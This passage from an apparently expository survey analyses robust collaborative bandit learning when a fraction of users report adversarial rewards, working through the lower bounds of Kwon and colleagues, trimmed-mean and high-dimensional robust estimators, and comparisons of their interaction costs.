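For α = 0.1, L = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁵, the largest n covered by the lemma is

0.01 × 0.01 / (10⁻¹⁰ × 13.8) ≈ 72,000.

Learning from one user alone takes on the order of 1/ε² = 10¹⁰ interactions. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) shows that a learner that names the best of K actions with an error probability below one third needs at least K/(70ε²) rewards on some problem in which the best action is ε better than the rest. The hard problems in the proof have the same rewards as the honest users here, ½ + ε for one action and ½ for the others. For two actions and ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 286 million, and a normal approximation puts the actual requirement for a success rate of ⅔ at about 1.9 billion.

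If a million honest users share that work, each contributes about 1,900 rewards. With 72,000 rewards from each, a site that pools the data from honest users and tries both actions equally often would choose correctly 99.6 percent of the time. But if a tenth of the users are adversarial, the site can only guess. To cause this, each adversary needs to click on the better headline only about six or seven times fewer than the 36,000 expected from a fair coin, while chance alone moves a user's total by about 134 clicks in either direction.

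These figures require a very small gap. Kwon and colleagues assume ε < 0.01α/log L, which for α = 0.1 and a million users is 0.000072, or about seven extra clicks in 100,000 visits. At that gap, the bound is 100 log L, or about 1,380 interactions. For a gap of one percentage point, which a site might care about, the formula gives n = 0.07, which is less than one interaction, so the lemma gives no useful bound.

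Much of this is due to loose constants. The cut could be at the point where the difference turns negative, and a distance of L⁻² per user would be small enough for the contradiction. With these changes, the same construction covers about 500,000 interactions per user at ε = 10⁻⁵, but the factor log L remains.

### Adversaries in both worlds

A more symmetric pair of worlds removes the logarithm. One headline has a known click rate of ½, and honest users click on the other with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. The gap is again ε, but both worlds now contain adversaries. Qiao and Valiant prove their estimation bound using such a pair, with honest rates of (1 ± α/√(2n))/2.

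By the mixture condition from the estimation problem, the adversaries can make the two populations identical whenever n ≤ α²/(4(1 − α)²ε²). The tape argument then applies, so the learner's policy has the same distribution in both worlds. A policy within ε/3 of the best must show the uncertain headline at least ⅔ of the time if that headline is better and at most ⅓ of the time if it is worse. No policy satisfies both conditions, so for any number of users, the learner succeeds with probability at most ½ in at least one of the worlds.

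| | Adversaries only in the biased world | Adversaries in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rates for the action in question | ½ and ½ + ε | ½ − ε and ½ + ε |
| Populations | L⁻³ apart | identical |
| Interactions covered | 0.01α²/(ε² log L) | α²/(4(1 − α)²ε²) |
| Limit on the number of users | a power of 1/ε | none |
| α = 0.1, L = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁵ | about 72,000 | about 31 million |
| α = 0.1, L = 10⁶, ε = 0.01 | none | 30 |

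The symmetric pair does better because the adversaries no longer have to imitate fair coins. If honest users in the better world produce too many sequences with a high surplus, the adversaries in the worse world can add the same sequences there. The common population can be any that both groups of adversaries can reach by adding sequences to those of honest users. In Kwon and colleagues' construction, the fair world has no adversaries, so the target is fixed and any excess in the biased world stays visible.

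For two actions, then, the factor log L and the limit on L come from the choice of worlds in the proof. They do not mean that a very large site needs fewer interactions per user.

### What the fair world is good for

In the fair world, unlike in the symmetric pair, the rewards contain no information about a*, so any learner's choices are independent of which action carries the label. With two actions, the learner can guess a* correctly at most half the time, and with ten actions, one time in ten.

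In the symmetric pair, the learner can tell that the uncertain headline is unusual, but not whether it is better or worse than ½. With three rewards per user and α = 0.1, the largest difference that adversaries can hide is between honest rates of 0.463 and 0.537. The pooled click rate is ½ in both worlds, but 13.9 percent of users click all three times, compared with 12.5 percent for a headline with fair-coin rewards. If a site had nine ordinary headlines, one like this and enough users, it could find the unusual one from a few rewards per user. It could then use the remaining interactions on that headline alone, so the other nine would add little to the loss per user.

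In the biased world of Kwon and colleagues, no action stands out in this way. Until the learner has tried a* more than n times with some user, its data look like data from the fair world, where it could pick a* only by chance. Their extension to many contexts and actions uses this to limit how often a learner can try the right actions with any one user.

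## Many contexts and actions: why the cost grows with the smaller number

A news site with readers in a hundred cities has to find the best headline for each city. If all users are honest, the site can recruit more of them to share the extra work, so no single user has to contribute more. Kwon and colleagues prove that this stops working when some users are adversarial. The amount each user has to contribute then grows with the number of contexts or the number of actions, whichever is smaller, and recruiting more users hardly reduces it.

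### The theorem and its conditions

Their Theorem 4.1 assumes uniform contexts, which means that each visit brings any of the S contexts with probability 1/S. It also assumes that α is below 1/3 and that L is at most polynomial in S, A and 1/ε. Then, for any constant β > 0, there are problems on which no algorithm with on the order of

min(S, A)^(1−β) · α²/ε²

interactions per user finds an ε-optimal policy with probability above ⅔.

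The constant β can be as small as we like. With β = 0.01 and S = A = 100, the factor in front is 95.5 instead of 100. However, the smaller β is, the larger S and A must be for the theorem to apply. In the abstract, Kwon and colleagues omit β and give the bound as min(S, A) · α²/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

The proof assumes α < 1/6, which is narrower than the theorem's condition. The corrupted fraction in the construction is almost certainly below 2α, and therefore below 1/3, so the two conditions agree. However, restating the bound in terms of the actual corrupted fraction divides it by about four.

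The difference in L is more serious. The proof assumes that L is at most a fixed power of min(S, A), while the theorem also allows powers of 1/ε. The theorem's condition is too broad when ε is extremely small compared with 1/S and 1/A, because L can then be large enough for a strategy to beat the bound. The proof's narrower condition excludes this case.

### One hidden best action per context

The proof reuses the fair world and the biased world from the problem with two actions. In the fair world, every reward is a fair coin flip. In the biased world, each context s has its own best action a*(s), which Kwon and colleagues draw at random from the A actions. The draws are independent across contexts, so nothing the learner finds out about one context helps it in another. Honest users return a 1 with probability ½ + ε for the best action in the current context and ½ for all others.

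We call it a hit when the learner picks the best action for the current context. Each adversarial user has a single list of n prepared rewards, shared across all contexts, and returns the next entry at every hit. As before, the lists make the rewards from hits look like fair coin flips. As long as no user has received more than n hits, the data from all L users are within total variation distance L⁻³ of data from the fair world.

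The length of the lists is still n = 0.01α²/(ε² log L), about 72,000 for α = 0.1, a million users and ε = 10⁻⁵. With two actions, a learner that guesses at random gets a hit about half the time, so the numbers of hits and interactions differ only by a factor of about two. With many actions, hits are rare. From here on, N is the number of interactions per user, and we need to find how large N can be before some user has received n hits.

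### How often a guess is right

In the fair world, the rewards contain no information about the best actions, so we can treat a*(s) as drawn for each context after the learner has finished. Each pick is then a hit with probability 1/A, and a user with N interactions gets N/A hits on average. The proof also requires every one of the L users to stay below n hits. How far a user's hits can exceed the average depends on how often the same contexts recur.

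Suppose first that there are far more contexts than actions. A user then meets most contexts once or not at all, so the hits come from many separate guesses and chance largely averages out. Every user's share of hits is close to 1/A, and reaching n hits takes about nA interactions.

When there are far more actions than contexts, the same few contexts recur. The learner can stick to one action per context with each user, and if that action is right, every visit to the context is a hit. But for any given user, the learner guesses right in k particular contexts with probability only A^(−k). If the number of users is a fixed power of A, the learner is unlikely to guess right in more than a constant number of contexts for any user. Each context accounts for about N/S of a user's N interactions, so reaching n hits takes on the order of Sn interactions.

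The bound contains the smaller of S and A because a learner that guesses can collect hits in either way, and never needs on the order of SAn interactions to reach n hits with some user.

The table shows this for a million users and n = 72,000. Whatever the learner does, there is a more than 99 percent chance that no user's share of hits exceeds the value in the third column.

| Contexts | Actions | Largest share of hits | Interactions before any user has 72,000 hits | As a multiple of n |
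|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.4% | 690,000 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 12% | 600,000 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | 1,800,000 | 25 |

With ten actions and a million contexts, the multiple is almost exactly A. In the other two rows, it is well below min(S, A) = 100, because with a million users, random guesses can be right far more often than average for some of them. If the learner picks one of 100 actions at random for each user and context, it guesses right in one context out of 100 for the average user, but in nine or more for about one user in a million.

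### The bound for all users at once

To turn this into a proof, fix one user and let N_s be the number of times this user meets context s, and X_s the number of hits among those interactions. X_s has mean N_s/A and variance at most N_s²/A, and it never exceeds N_s. The variance is largest when the learner always picks the same action in that context. The hit counts for different contexts are independent because the best actions are independent.

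Kwon and colleagues then apply Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but also makes use of the variances. Let N_max be the largest of the N_s. The sum of all N_s² is at most N · N_max, so with t = n − N/A,

P(n or more hits) ≤ exp( −(t²/2) / (N · N_max/A + N_max · t/3) ).

If the average number of hits, N/A, is at most a tenth of n, then t is at least 0.9n and the right-hand side is at most exp(−n/N_max). The bound therefore depends on how many hits a single lucky guess can bring. If every context contributes only a small part of n, a user needs many lucky guesses to reach n hits, which is very unlikely.

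Drawing contexts uniformly keeps N_max small. A user meets each context N/S times on average, and it is very unlikely that any user meets any context much more than 2N/S + O(log L) times. The log L term accounts for taking the maximum over all L users.

Kwon and colleagues set N = n · min(S, A)^(1−β), so the average number of hits is below n/10 once A^β exceeds 10. If N/S is the larger part of N_max, n/N_max is at least of order S^β. Otherwise, it is of order n/log L. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of L users reaches n hits is at most L times the probability for one user. This bound falls below L⁻² only if n/N_max exceeds 3 log L, so both S^β and n/log L must be much larger than log L.

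The lemma requires S^(β/2) > log L, so β must be large for realistic numbers of users and contexts. For a million users and S = 100, β must exceed 1.14. But then min(S, A)^(1−β) is below 1, and the theorem adds nothing to the bound for two actions. With β = ½ and a million users, the lemma requires more than 36,000 contexts.

The same inequality gives a more useful result if we choose N differently. Let N be a small constant times

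n · min(S/log L, A).

The condition on n/N_max then holds without any β, provided that n is well above log² L. With a hundred contexts and a million users, the factor S/log L is 7.2, close to the 8.3 in the table for a hundred actions. This version also matches the abstract, where the loss is only logarithmic. The bound weakens as users join, and when log L is as large as S, it cancels the factor S completely.

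### From a good policy to a contradiction

So far the argument applies only to the fair world, where there is nothing to learn. It extends to the biased world because the learner's data look the same in both worlds until some user has received more than n hits. Whether this event happens depends only on the first n entries of each user's list, since the pick that produces hit n + 1 comes before its reward. The probability of the event therefore differs between the worlds by at most L⁻³. It is at most L⁻² in the fair world, so it is at most L⁻² + L⁻³ in the biased world.

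Now suppose that an algorithm uses at most N/2 interactions per user and, in the biased world, returns a policy within ε/3 of the best with probability at least ⅔. As with two actions, such a policy must hit on at least ⅔ of visits. If the learner follows this policy for another N/2 interactions with each user, each user receives about N/3 hits, which is far more than n when min(S, A) is large. A learner with N interactions per user would therefore exceed n hits with probability close to ⅔, which contradicts the upper bound of about L⁻² that we just proved.

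Kwon and colleagues express the contradiction using a test that outputs "biased" if some user receives more than n hits and "fair" otherwise. If both worlds are equally likely, the test is right with probability about ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅔ = 5/6, but the data from the two worlds are too similar for any test to do noticeably better than a coin flip.

The second half of the interactions is used only in the proof. No site has to run the policy for that long, and including these extra interactions weakens the bound by at most a factor of 2.

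The argument yields a stronger conclusion than the theorem. An algorithm that found a good policy with probability p would pass n hits with probability close to p, so p can be at most about L⁻², or one in a trillion for a million users. Blind guessing almost never succeeds with many contexts, because the learner would have to guess right in two thirds of them, whereas with two actions it succeeds half the time. Kwon and colleagues use a different argument to reach a weaker version of this result. They argue that if an algorithm succeeded with any constant probability, one could repeat it until it succeeded almost always, so the theorem rules out such algorithms too.

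Even 300,000 interactions per user are too few to learn a mediocre policy. When S = A = 100, no user is likely to have 72,000 hits after 600,000 interactions. If the learner had a policy after 300,000 interactions that hit on a quarter of visits, the remaining 300,000 would bring about 75,000 hits per user, which exceeds that limit. So after 300,000 interactions with each of a million users, the learner still misses the best action on more than three visits in four.

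### A hundred contexts and a hundred actions

As an example without constants and logarithms, let S = A = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Adversaries can then disguise n = α²/ε² = 100 hits per user. A learner that guesses is right once in 100 interactions, so it needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000 interactions to collect 100 hits from a user.

| | Interactions per user |
|---|---|
| Each user alone, SA/ε² | 100,000,000 |
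| A million users, one tenth adversarial, at least min(S, A) · α²/ε² | 10,000 |
| A million users, all honest, SA/(Lε²) | 100 |

Sharing data still saves a lot of work. According to slides by Kwon and colleagues, collaboration can reduce the work per user to no less than α²/max(S, A) of what a user would need to do alone, which is one ten-thousandth in this example. With a hundred million honest users, one interaction each would be enough, but with adversaries each user would still need 10,000.

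A lower bound of this kind is informative only if it exceeds what honest users would need. Ignoring constants, the bound min(S, A) · α²/ε² exceeds the honest-user requirement SA/(Lε²) when the number of users L is greater than max(S, A)/α², which is 10,000 in this example.

The constants in the proof make a large difference. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the table of hits implies that the learner needs at least about 490,000 interactions with each of a million users. (The learner would need another 110,000 to pass 72,000 hits with a good policy.) But if all million users were honest, the learner would still need on the order of 100 million interactions with each to learn 10,000 click rates this precisely. The proven bound exceeds the number needed with honest users only when there are several hundred million users. The theorem establishes how the required number of interactions grows, but a site can't use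 it to work out how many it would actually need.

### Enough users to test every policy

The theorem needs a limit on L because a site with enough users can avoid the factor min(S, A). There are A^S policies that assign one action to each context. Kwon and colleagues propose dividing the users into A^S groups and having each group test one of these policies. The site can estimate a policy's value for each user to within roughly ε from about 1/ε² interactions with that user. It can then take the median estimate in each group and choose the policy with the highest median. The number of interactions per user does not depend on S or A.

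With S = A = 10, there are 10¹⁰ policies, so the site needs ten billion groups. One user per group is not enough, because one user in ten is adversarial. If the site assigns users at random, groups of about fifty give about a 99 percent chance that adversaries are a minority in every group. The site would then need 500 billion users, about sixty times the world's population. With S = A = 100, there are 10²⁰⁰ policies, and the site could not carry out the strategy in practice.

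It avoids the lower bound because one group happens to test the best policy from the start. Every interaction with that group's members is a hit, so they exceed n hits after little more than n interactions, even though the learner does not yet know which group they are in.

The strategy also shows why the theorem should not allow L to be any power of 1/ε. If ε is as small as A^(−S), then 1/ε equals the number of policies, and setting L to a slightly higher power of 1/ε allows large enough groups. The site could then learn with about 1/ε² interactions per user, while the theorem as stated would require more whenever min(S, A)^(1−β) · α² is large. This problem does not arise for ordinary values of ε.

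The factor fades long before there is a group for every policy. Kwon and colleagues note in their slides that it disappears when log L grows faster than S, which happens early in small problems. If S = A = 10 and the learner assigns a random policy to each of a million users, about nine of them receive a policy that is right in at least seven of the ten contexts. Such a user has n hits after at most about 1.4n interactions, so the counting argument barely improves on the bound for two actions.

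That does not give the learner a way to succeed with so few interactions. At ε = 10⁻⁵, a user whose policy is right in seven contexts out of ten makes 0.7 more clicks than expected in 100,000 visits, while chance moves the total by about 158 clicks, so the learner cannot pick out these nine users. The proof stops working once anyone has received n hits, whether or not the learner could benefit from them.

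### Small gaps, varied contexts and informed adversaries

The theorem covers only very small gaps between the best action and the others. Kwon and colleagues assume that ε is at most 0.01α/(log L)^(3/2), which for α = 0.1 and a million users is about 0.00002, or two extra clicks in 100,000 visits. The condition for two actions allowed seven extra clicks. The stricter condition ensures that n is well above log² L. Otherwise, a user who happens to meet one context unusually often could collect a large part of the n hits from a single lucky guess.

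The proof therefore doesn't show how the cost depends on S and A when the gap is one percentage point. The symmetric pair of worlds from the two-action problem still rules out learning from 30 interactions per user, because a site with many cities might face the same choice between two headlines in every city.

Uneven contexts weaken the bound gradually. Suppose half of all visits come from one city. If we pick a headline at random for each user and always show it in that city, one user in A gets a hit on every visit from there and reaches n hits after about 2n interactions, so the original construction fails. We can repair it by making all headlines equally good in the large city and hiding the best ones only in the other cities. To keep the same average loss, the gap in those cities must be 2ε, which divides the number of hits the adversaries can disguise by four. Only half the visits can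 now produce hits, which doubles the number of interactions needed to collect them, so the bound falls by half overall.

If the less common contexts are equally likely and together account for a share q of visits, the same repair multiplies the bound by q. With q = 0.01 and min(S, A) = 100, this cancels the extra factor. Kwon and colleagues report that their algorithm can also need less data when some contexts are more common than others.

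A user's context must also vary between visits. In the slides of Kwon and colleagues, the context is a search keyword, which fits this assumption well, but a visitor's city fits it badly because most people stay in one place. If the site always shows such a visitor the same headline, either all of its picks are hits or none are, and some visitors have received n hits after only n interactions.

The contexts in the hard problems also have nothing in common, but in practice a headline that does well in Lisbon probably does well in Porto. If the site knows in advance which cities share a best headline, it can treat each group as one context, and S in the bound becomes the number of groups. Kwon and colleagues list linear bandits, where a small number of shared parameters determine the rewards of all actions, as a direction for further work.

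Finally, the adversaries need to know much more than they did with two actions. Each must recognise the best action in every context, which is what the site is trying to learn. Suppose they know it in only half the contexts and return fair coin flips for every action in the rest. In the contexts where they flip coins, the pooled click rate of the best action is ½ + (1 − α)ε. With enough users, the site can detect the excess over ½ from very few interactions with each user, so it soon has a policy that loses only ε/2.

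Adversaries who do not know the best action in a context can still promote a decoy by clicking on some other action with probability slightly above one half. The site would then find two actions per context with raised click rates, and it could drop all the others even though it could not yet tell which of the two was better. A learner that guesses between two actions hits half the time, so it reaches n hits after about 2n interactions with a user, however large S and A are.

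## How close algorithms come to the contextual-bandit limit

Kwon and colleagues also give algorithms that need on the order of min(S, A) · α/ε² interactions per user. Their lower bound depends on contexts, actions and accuracy in the same way, but has α² instead of α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for S = A = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the algorithms need about 100,000 interactions per user and the lower bound is 10,000.

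### Few contexts: one action per user and a trimmed mean

Suppose there is only one context. The site divides its users at random into A groups and shows each group a single headline throughout. It averages each user's n rewards, then combines the averages within each group using a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

For example, suppose a group has ten users with 100 visits each. Nine are honest, with click rates of 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.58, which average 0.50. The tenth is adversarial and can pull the average of all ten down to 0.45 by never clicking, or up to 0.55 by always clicking. The site can limit this effect by dropping the highest and lowest of the ten rates before averaging. If the adversary never clicks, the site drops the adversary's 0 and the honest 0.58, and the other eight rates average 0.49. If the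 adversary always clicks, the trimmed average is 0.51. An adversary whose rate is within the honest range may not be dropped, but the trimmed average still lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

*Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) analyses a variant of the trimmed mean that moves extreme values to a cut-off instead of dropping them. It uses half of the data to choose the cut-offs and averages the other half after applying them. If the honest values have standard deviation σ and there are enough of them, the error is at most of order σ√α. This guarantee covers a stronger adversary than the one here, described in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) as seeing the whole clean sample before choosing which points to replace. Adversarial users cannot replace anyone else's average.

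Kwon and colleagues assume that rewards have variance at most 1, so a user's average over n rewards has standard deviation at most 1/√n. The error of the trimmed mean is then of order √(α/n), which falls to ε at n = α/ε². They prove in Proposition 3.1 that with α < 1/3 and at least on the order of A log A/α users, this many interactions per user are enough to estimate all A mean rewards to within ε with probability at least 0.9, so the action with the highest estimate is within 2ε of the best. Each group has about log A/α members, enough to keep its share of adversaries close to α. The proof uses the trimmed mean for α below 1/16 and allows a median-based estimator for larger α.

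With S equally common contexts, the site repeats the procedure for each one. A user shows a given context on only one visit in S, so the requirement rises to Sα/ε².

### Many contexts: one vector per user

For 10,000 cities, two headlines, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this procedure would take on the order of 10 million interactions per user. The second method of Kwon and colleagues takes about αA/ε² = 2,000. When a user's 2,000 interactions are spread over 10,000 cities, few cities appear more than once.

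At that point, a separate trimmed mean for each city and headline no longer works. Most users in each estimate contribute only one reward, so the error is of order α, as with anonymous rewards. It can be larger because adversarial users choose which context to show. With a million users, about 163,000 of the 900,000 honest ones show a given city at least once. If all 100,000 adversaries show it too, they make up 38 percent of the users seen there.

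Kwon and colleagues instead turn each user's data into a vector with SA entries, one for each pair of context and action. The site picks actions at random, adds each reward to the matching entry and multiplies the totals by SA/n. With four contexts, two actions and two interactions, a user who clicked once has a vector with one 4 and seven zeros. A single vector gives almost no information about the mean rewards, but the honest users' vectors average to those means because each interaction falls on a given entry with probability 1/(SA).

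A high-dimensional robust mean estimator looks at combinations of entries as well as at single ones. For any direction (a weighted sum of the entries, with squared weights adding up to 1), the honest users' values have variance of order SA/n or less. Suppose the adversaries shift the overall average by Δ in some direction. As they are only a fraction α of the users, their own values must lie Δ/α away on average, which adds about

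α(Δ/α)² = Δ²/α

to the variance in that direction. Once Δ is well above √(αSA/n), this extra variance exceeds what honest users could produce. One common type of estimator searches for the direction with the largest variance, gives less weight to the users who cause it, and repeats this until no direction stands out. Adversaries who push thousands of cities slightly the same way become visible when the entries are added up, although no single entry gives them away.

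Kwon and colleagues use Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge's 2019 estimator, which runs in time roughly proportional to LSA/α⁶. Proposition 3.3 requires on the order of SA log(SA)/α users and bounds the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true mean rewards by O(√(αSA/n)), again with probability at least 0.9. The learner then picks the action with the highest estimate in each context. This policy's loss is an average over S contexts, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most 2/√S times that distance, or O(√(αA/n)). The number of contexts cancels, so αA/ε² interactions per user are enough.

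This guarantee limits only the total squared error. Adversaries can concentrate the error on a few cities, where the policy may be badly wrong, but these cities account for few visits. Estimates accurate enough to discard bad headlines in each city would help a learner achieve low regret. Kwon and colleagues suggest exploring with about one in every √S users and giving everyone else the latest policy, which requires on the order of S^(3/2)·A users. They leave open whether an algorithm can achieve low regret for all users equally.

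### When some contexts are common

The full algorithm, Robust MCB, combines both methods. For each of the A most common contexts, it assigns each user one random action and takes trimmed means across users. In the remaining contexts, it picks a random action at every visit and uses the vector method.

To find the common contexts, the site first estimates the context frequencies with the high-dimensional estimator, after rescaling the entries so that common and rare contexts have similar variances. This step takes on the order of α/ε² interactions per user. The site cannot rely on counting because adversaries may show false contexts.

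Let ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ … be the context probabilities in descending order. By Theorem 5.1, the policy's loss is, with probability at least ⅔, of order K√(α/n), where

K = √ν₁ + … + √ν_A + √( A(ν_{A+1} + … + ν_S) ).

If S ≤ A, the first sum runs over all S contexts and the last term is zero. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of K²α/ε² interactions per user. If contexts are uniformly distributed, K² is of order min(S, A). If a single context accounts for almost all visits, K² is close to 1.

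Kwon and colleagues analyze the case in which the j-th most common context has probability proportional to 1/j^(1+γ). When γ < 1, the factor min(S, A) shrinks to min(S, A)^(1−γ), and when γ ≥ 1, only logarithms of min(S, A) remain. For S = A = 100, K² is 100 with uniform contexts, about 35 with γ = ½, 16 with γ = 1 and 5 with γ = 2. At γ = 1, the most common context accounts for 61 percent of visits.

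If one of 100 contexts takes half of all visits and the others share the rest equally, K² is about 60. The modified lower-bound construction for uneven contexts gave a similar reduction of one half.

### Simulations

Kwon and colleagues test Robust MCB on synthetic data only. The base setting has 10 contexts, 10 actions, 30 interactions per user and a number of users proportional to SA log(SA). One user in five is adversarial (α = 0.2), and the best action in each context is about 0.3 better than the others. They vary one parameter at a time and average the returned policy's loss over 50 independent runs.

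The experiments compare Robust MCB with two versions of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible mean reward. One version learns separately for each user, and the other pools all rewards regardless of user. Robust MCB outperforms both. The per-user version can learn little, because 30 interactions are too few to try each of the 100 combinations of context and action even once. Increasing S or A alone does not make Robust MCB's policy worse, as expected if the loss in performance depends on the smaller of the two.

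Another experiment uses 2 contexts, 5 actions, 500 users and 500 interactions per user. It includes an algorithm by Liu, Li and Li that is designed for a limited budget of corrupted rewards. A small fraction of adversarial users is enough to mislead this algorithm, while Robust MCB withstands them because it uses the account numbers.

With 20 contexts, 10 actions and 50 interactions per user, adding users improves the policy only until their number reaches the order of SA/α, ignoring logarithmic factors. With fewer users, the algorithm performs as if the corrupted fraction were SA/L. Above the threshold, only more data from each user improves the policy further.

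Robust MCB also needs a value for α. Kwon and colleagues set it to 0.1 and vary the true fraction from 0 to 0.3. The algorithm beats the alternatives when the true fraction is below 0.1 but starts to lose robustness when the fraction is higher. This agrees with Lugosi and Mendelson, who show that an upper bound on α is enough for the trimmed mean, though the error then depends on the bound instead of the true fraction. In the earlier example of ten users, the bound becomes too low if a second adversary who never clicks replaces the honest user with a rate of 0.50 and the site still drops only one rate at each end. One of the zeros then remains, and the estimate falls to 0.43.

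These experiments provide little evidence about the worst case. Kwon and colleagues do not describe how the simulated adversaries choose their rewards, and a gap of 0.3 is thousands of times larger than the gaps the lower-bound proof covers.

### The gap between α and α²

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/α, where α is the fraction of users who are adversarial. This factor is 10 when a tenth of users are adversarial and 1,000 when one in a thousand is. Kwon and colleagues list the gap as future work in their slides. In their paper, they attribute it to different assumptions about rewards, because the lower bound uses rewards of 0 and 1 while the algorithms require only bounded variance.

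When the only assumption about rewards is that their variance is bounded, the upper bound has the right order, at least with one context. Purchases, for example, give rewards that are usually zero and occasionally very large. Suppose every honest reward is 0 in one world. In a second world, 1 in 10,000 honest rewards is 100 and the rest are 0, so the mean is 0.01 and the variance is about 1. After 100 interactions each, just under 1 percent of honest users in the second world have returned a large reward. If 1 percent of users are adversarial, the two populations can look the same, because adversaries in the first world can imitate the honest users who returned a large reward in the second, while adversaries in the second always return 0.

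In general, a fraction α of adversaries can hide a difference of about √(α/n) in this way, so learning a mean to within ε takes on the order of α/ε² interactions per user. Lugosi and Mendelson use a similar distribution, mostly zero and rarely large, to show that no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than σ√α for all distributions with bounded variance.

Clicks do not allow such extremes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a user's average over n clicks differs from the true rate by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Even the most extreme fraction α of honest averages typically lie only about √(log(1/α)/n) from the true rate. Adversaries who hide among them, or who cause the site to trim them, can shift the result by only about

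α√(log(1/α)/n).

Lugosi and Mendelson prove that the trimmed mean achieves an error of this order for all sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are at least as light as a normal distribution's.

With clicks as rewards, the first algorithm therefore needs only on the order of Sα² log(1/α)/ε² interactions per user, which matches the lower bound for S ≤ A up to logarithms. For S = 1, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the estimate drops from 10,000 to about 460, while the lower bound is 100. The algorithm stays the same but needs more users, because each group must have on the order of log A/(α² log(1/α)) members to keep chance variation from exceeding the smaller error.

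### Light tails when contexts are many

Kwon and colleagues suggest that closing the gap for many contexts might require robust estimators for sub-Gaussian data with an unknown covariance, where the learner does not know how much the entries vary or how they vary together. Researchers have since made progress on such estimators. Many efficient methods rely on a certificate, which is a computer-checkable proof that the distribution has light tails in every direction. Earlier work had found certificates only for special families, such as distributions with independent entries. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) extends them to all sub-Gaussian distributions. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives robust mean estimators for a class of sub-Gaussian distributions with unknown covariance.

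These results do not apply directly to the users' vectors, because the vectors are not sub-Gaussian. With 10,000 cities, two headlines and 2,000 visits, each entry is 0 for more than 90 percent of honest users and at least 10 for those who clicked on that headline in that city. Like the purchases, each entry is usually zero and rarely large.

However, the learner only needs to compare policies, and a policy's value combines one entry from each context. To estimate this value from a single user's data, the site counts the clicks on visits where its random action matched the policy's and multiplies the count by A/n. All n visits can contribute to the estimate, so it has light tails even if no context occurs twice.

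Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, use the same property to learn a distribution over many symbols. A short batch misses most symbols, so even an honest batch can differ greatly from the true distribution. But for any fixed set of symbols, the share of an honest batch in that set is sub-Gaussian. Their algorithm looks for sets in which many batches have shares far from the median. It deletes each of these batches with probability proportional to the squared distance of its share from the median, and each deleted batch is adversarial with probability at least 0.95.

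We can apply Jain and Orlitsky's estimator to the bandit problem by treating each visit as one of 2SA symbols, which records the context, the random action and whether the user clicked. With at least on the order of SA/(α² log(1/α)) users, the estimator learns the distribution of symbols in polynomial time to within a total variation distance of order α√(log(1/α)/n). A policy's value is A times the probability that the random action agrees with the policy and the user clicks. The error in the value is therefore at most A times the total variation distance, so on the order of A²α² log(1/α)/ε² interactions per user are enough for an error of ε. When there are only a few actions, this closes the gap up to constants and logarithms, but the proven constants are large, including a factor of 100 in Jain and Orlitsky's theorem.

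*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same order of error with a different polynomial-time method, and its analysis shows where the extra factor in Kwon and colleagues' bound comes from. An estimator that uses only an upper limit on the honest variance, of order 1/n, cannot detect a shift Δ until the added variance, Δ²/α, reaches about 1/n, so an error of √(α/n) remains. But for a set of symbols with probability p, the variance of an honest user's share is exactly p(1 − p)/n. An estimator that compares the observed variance with this value can detect an excess as small as α log(1/α)/n. The adversaries can then shift the share by at most about α√(log(1/α)/n).

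Kamath and colleagues also prove that statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of limited precision, cannot avoid the remaining factor √log(1/α) with polynomially limited resources, provided that n is at least log(1/α). This supports the suspicion of Chen, Li and Moitra that efficient methods cannot remove the factor.

Because of the factor A², the estimator needs fewer interactions than the vector method only if Aα log(1/α) is below 1. For α = 0.01, this means at most 21 actions.

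A learner with unlimited computing power can do better. For each of the A^S policies, it estimates the policy's value separately from each user's data and takes the trimmed mean of these estimates across users. It then picks the policy with the highest result. A random action agrees with a given policy with probability 1/A, so an estimate from one user's n interactions has variance of order A/n. The trimmed mean has an error of order α√(A log(1/α)/n), so Aα² log(1/α)/ε² interactions per user are enough. To make all the estimates accurate at once, the site needs on the order of S log A/(α² log(1/α)) users. The earlier strategy needed more than A^S users because it tested each policy on its own group, whereas here every user's data help to evaluate every policy.

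The table compares these methods for clicks when there are at least as many contexts as actions, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001. It leaves out constants.

| Method | Interactions per user | A = 2 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per user, bounded variance | Aα/ε² | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Learning the distribution of symbols | A²α² log(1/α)/ε² | 1,800 | 4,600,000 |
| Trimmed mean for every policy | Aα² log(1/α)/ε² | 920 | 46,000 |
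| Lower bound | Aα²/ε² | 200 | 10,000 |

For clicks, then, the lower bound is essentially tight in the number of interactions. The remaining difficulty is computing time. With S = A = 100, the last method would have to compute 10²⁰⁰ trimmed means, and none of the polynomial-time estimators above matches its guarantee when there are many actions.

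## Regret of collaborating agents in linear bandits and on networks

In the problems so far, one site chooses what every user sees and is judged only on its final policy. In this section, the users are agents that choose for themselves, keep the rewards they earn and share reports, like people who try restaurants and post reviews. Their performance is measured by regret, which includes the reward they lose while experimenting. Each agent acts once in each of T rounds, so T replaces n as the number of interactions per user.

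### Linear bandits

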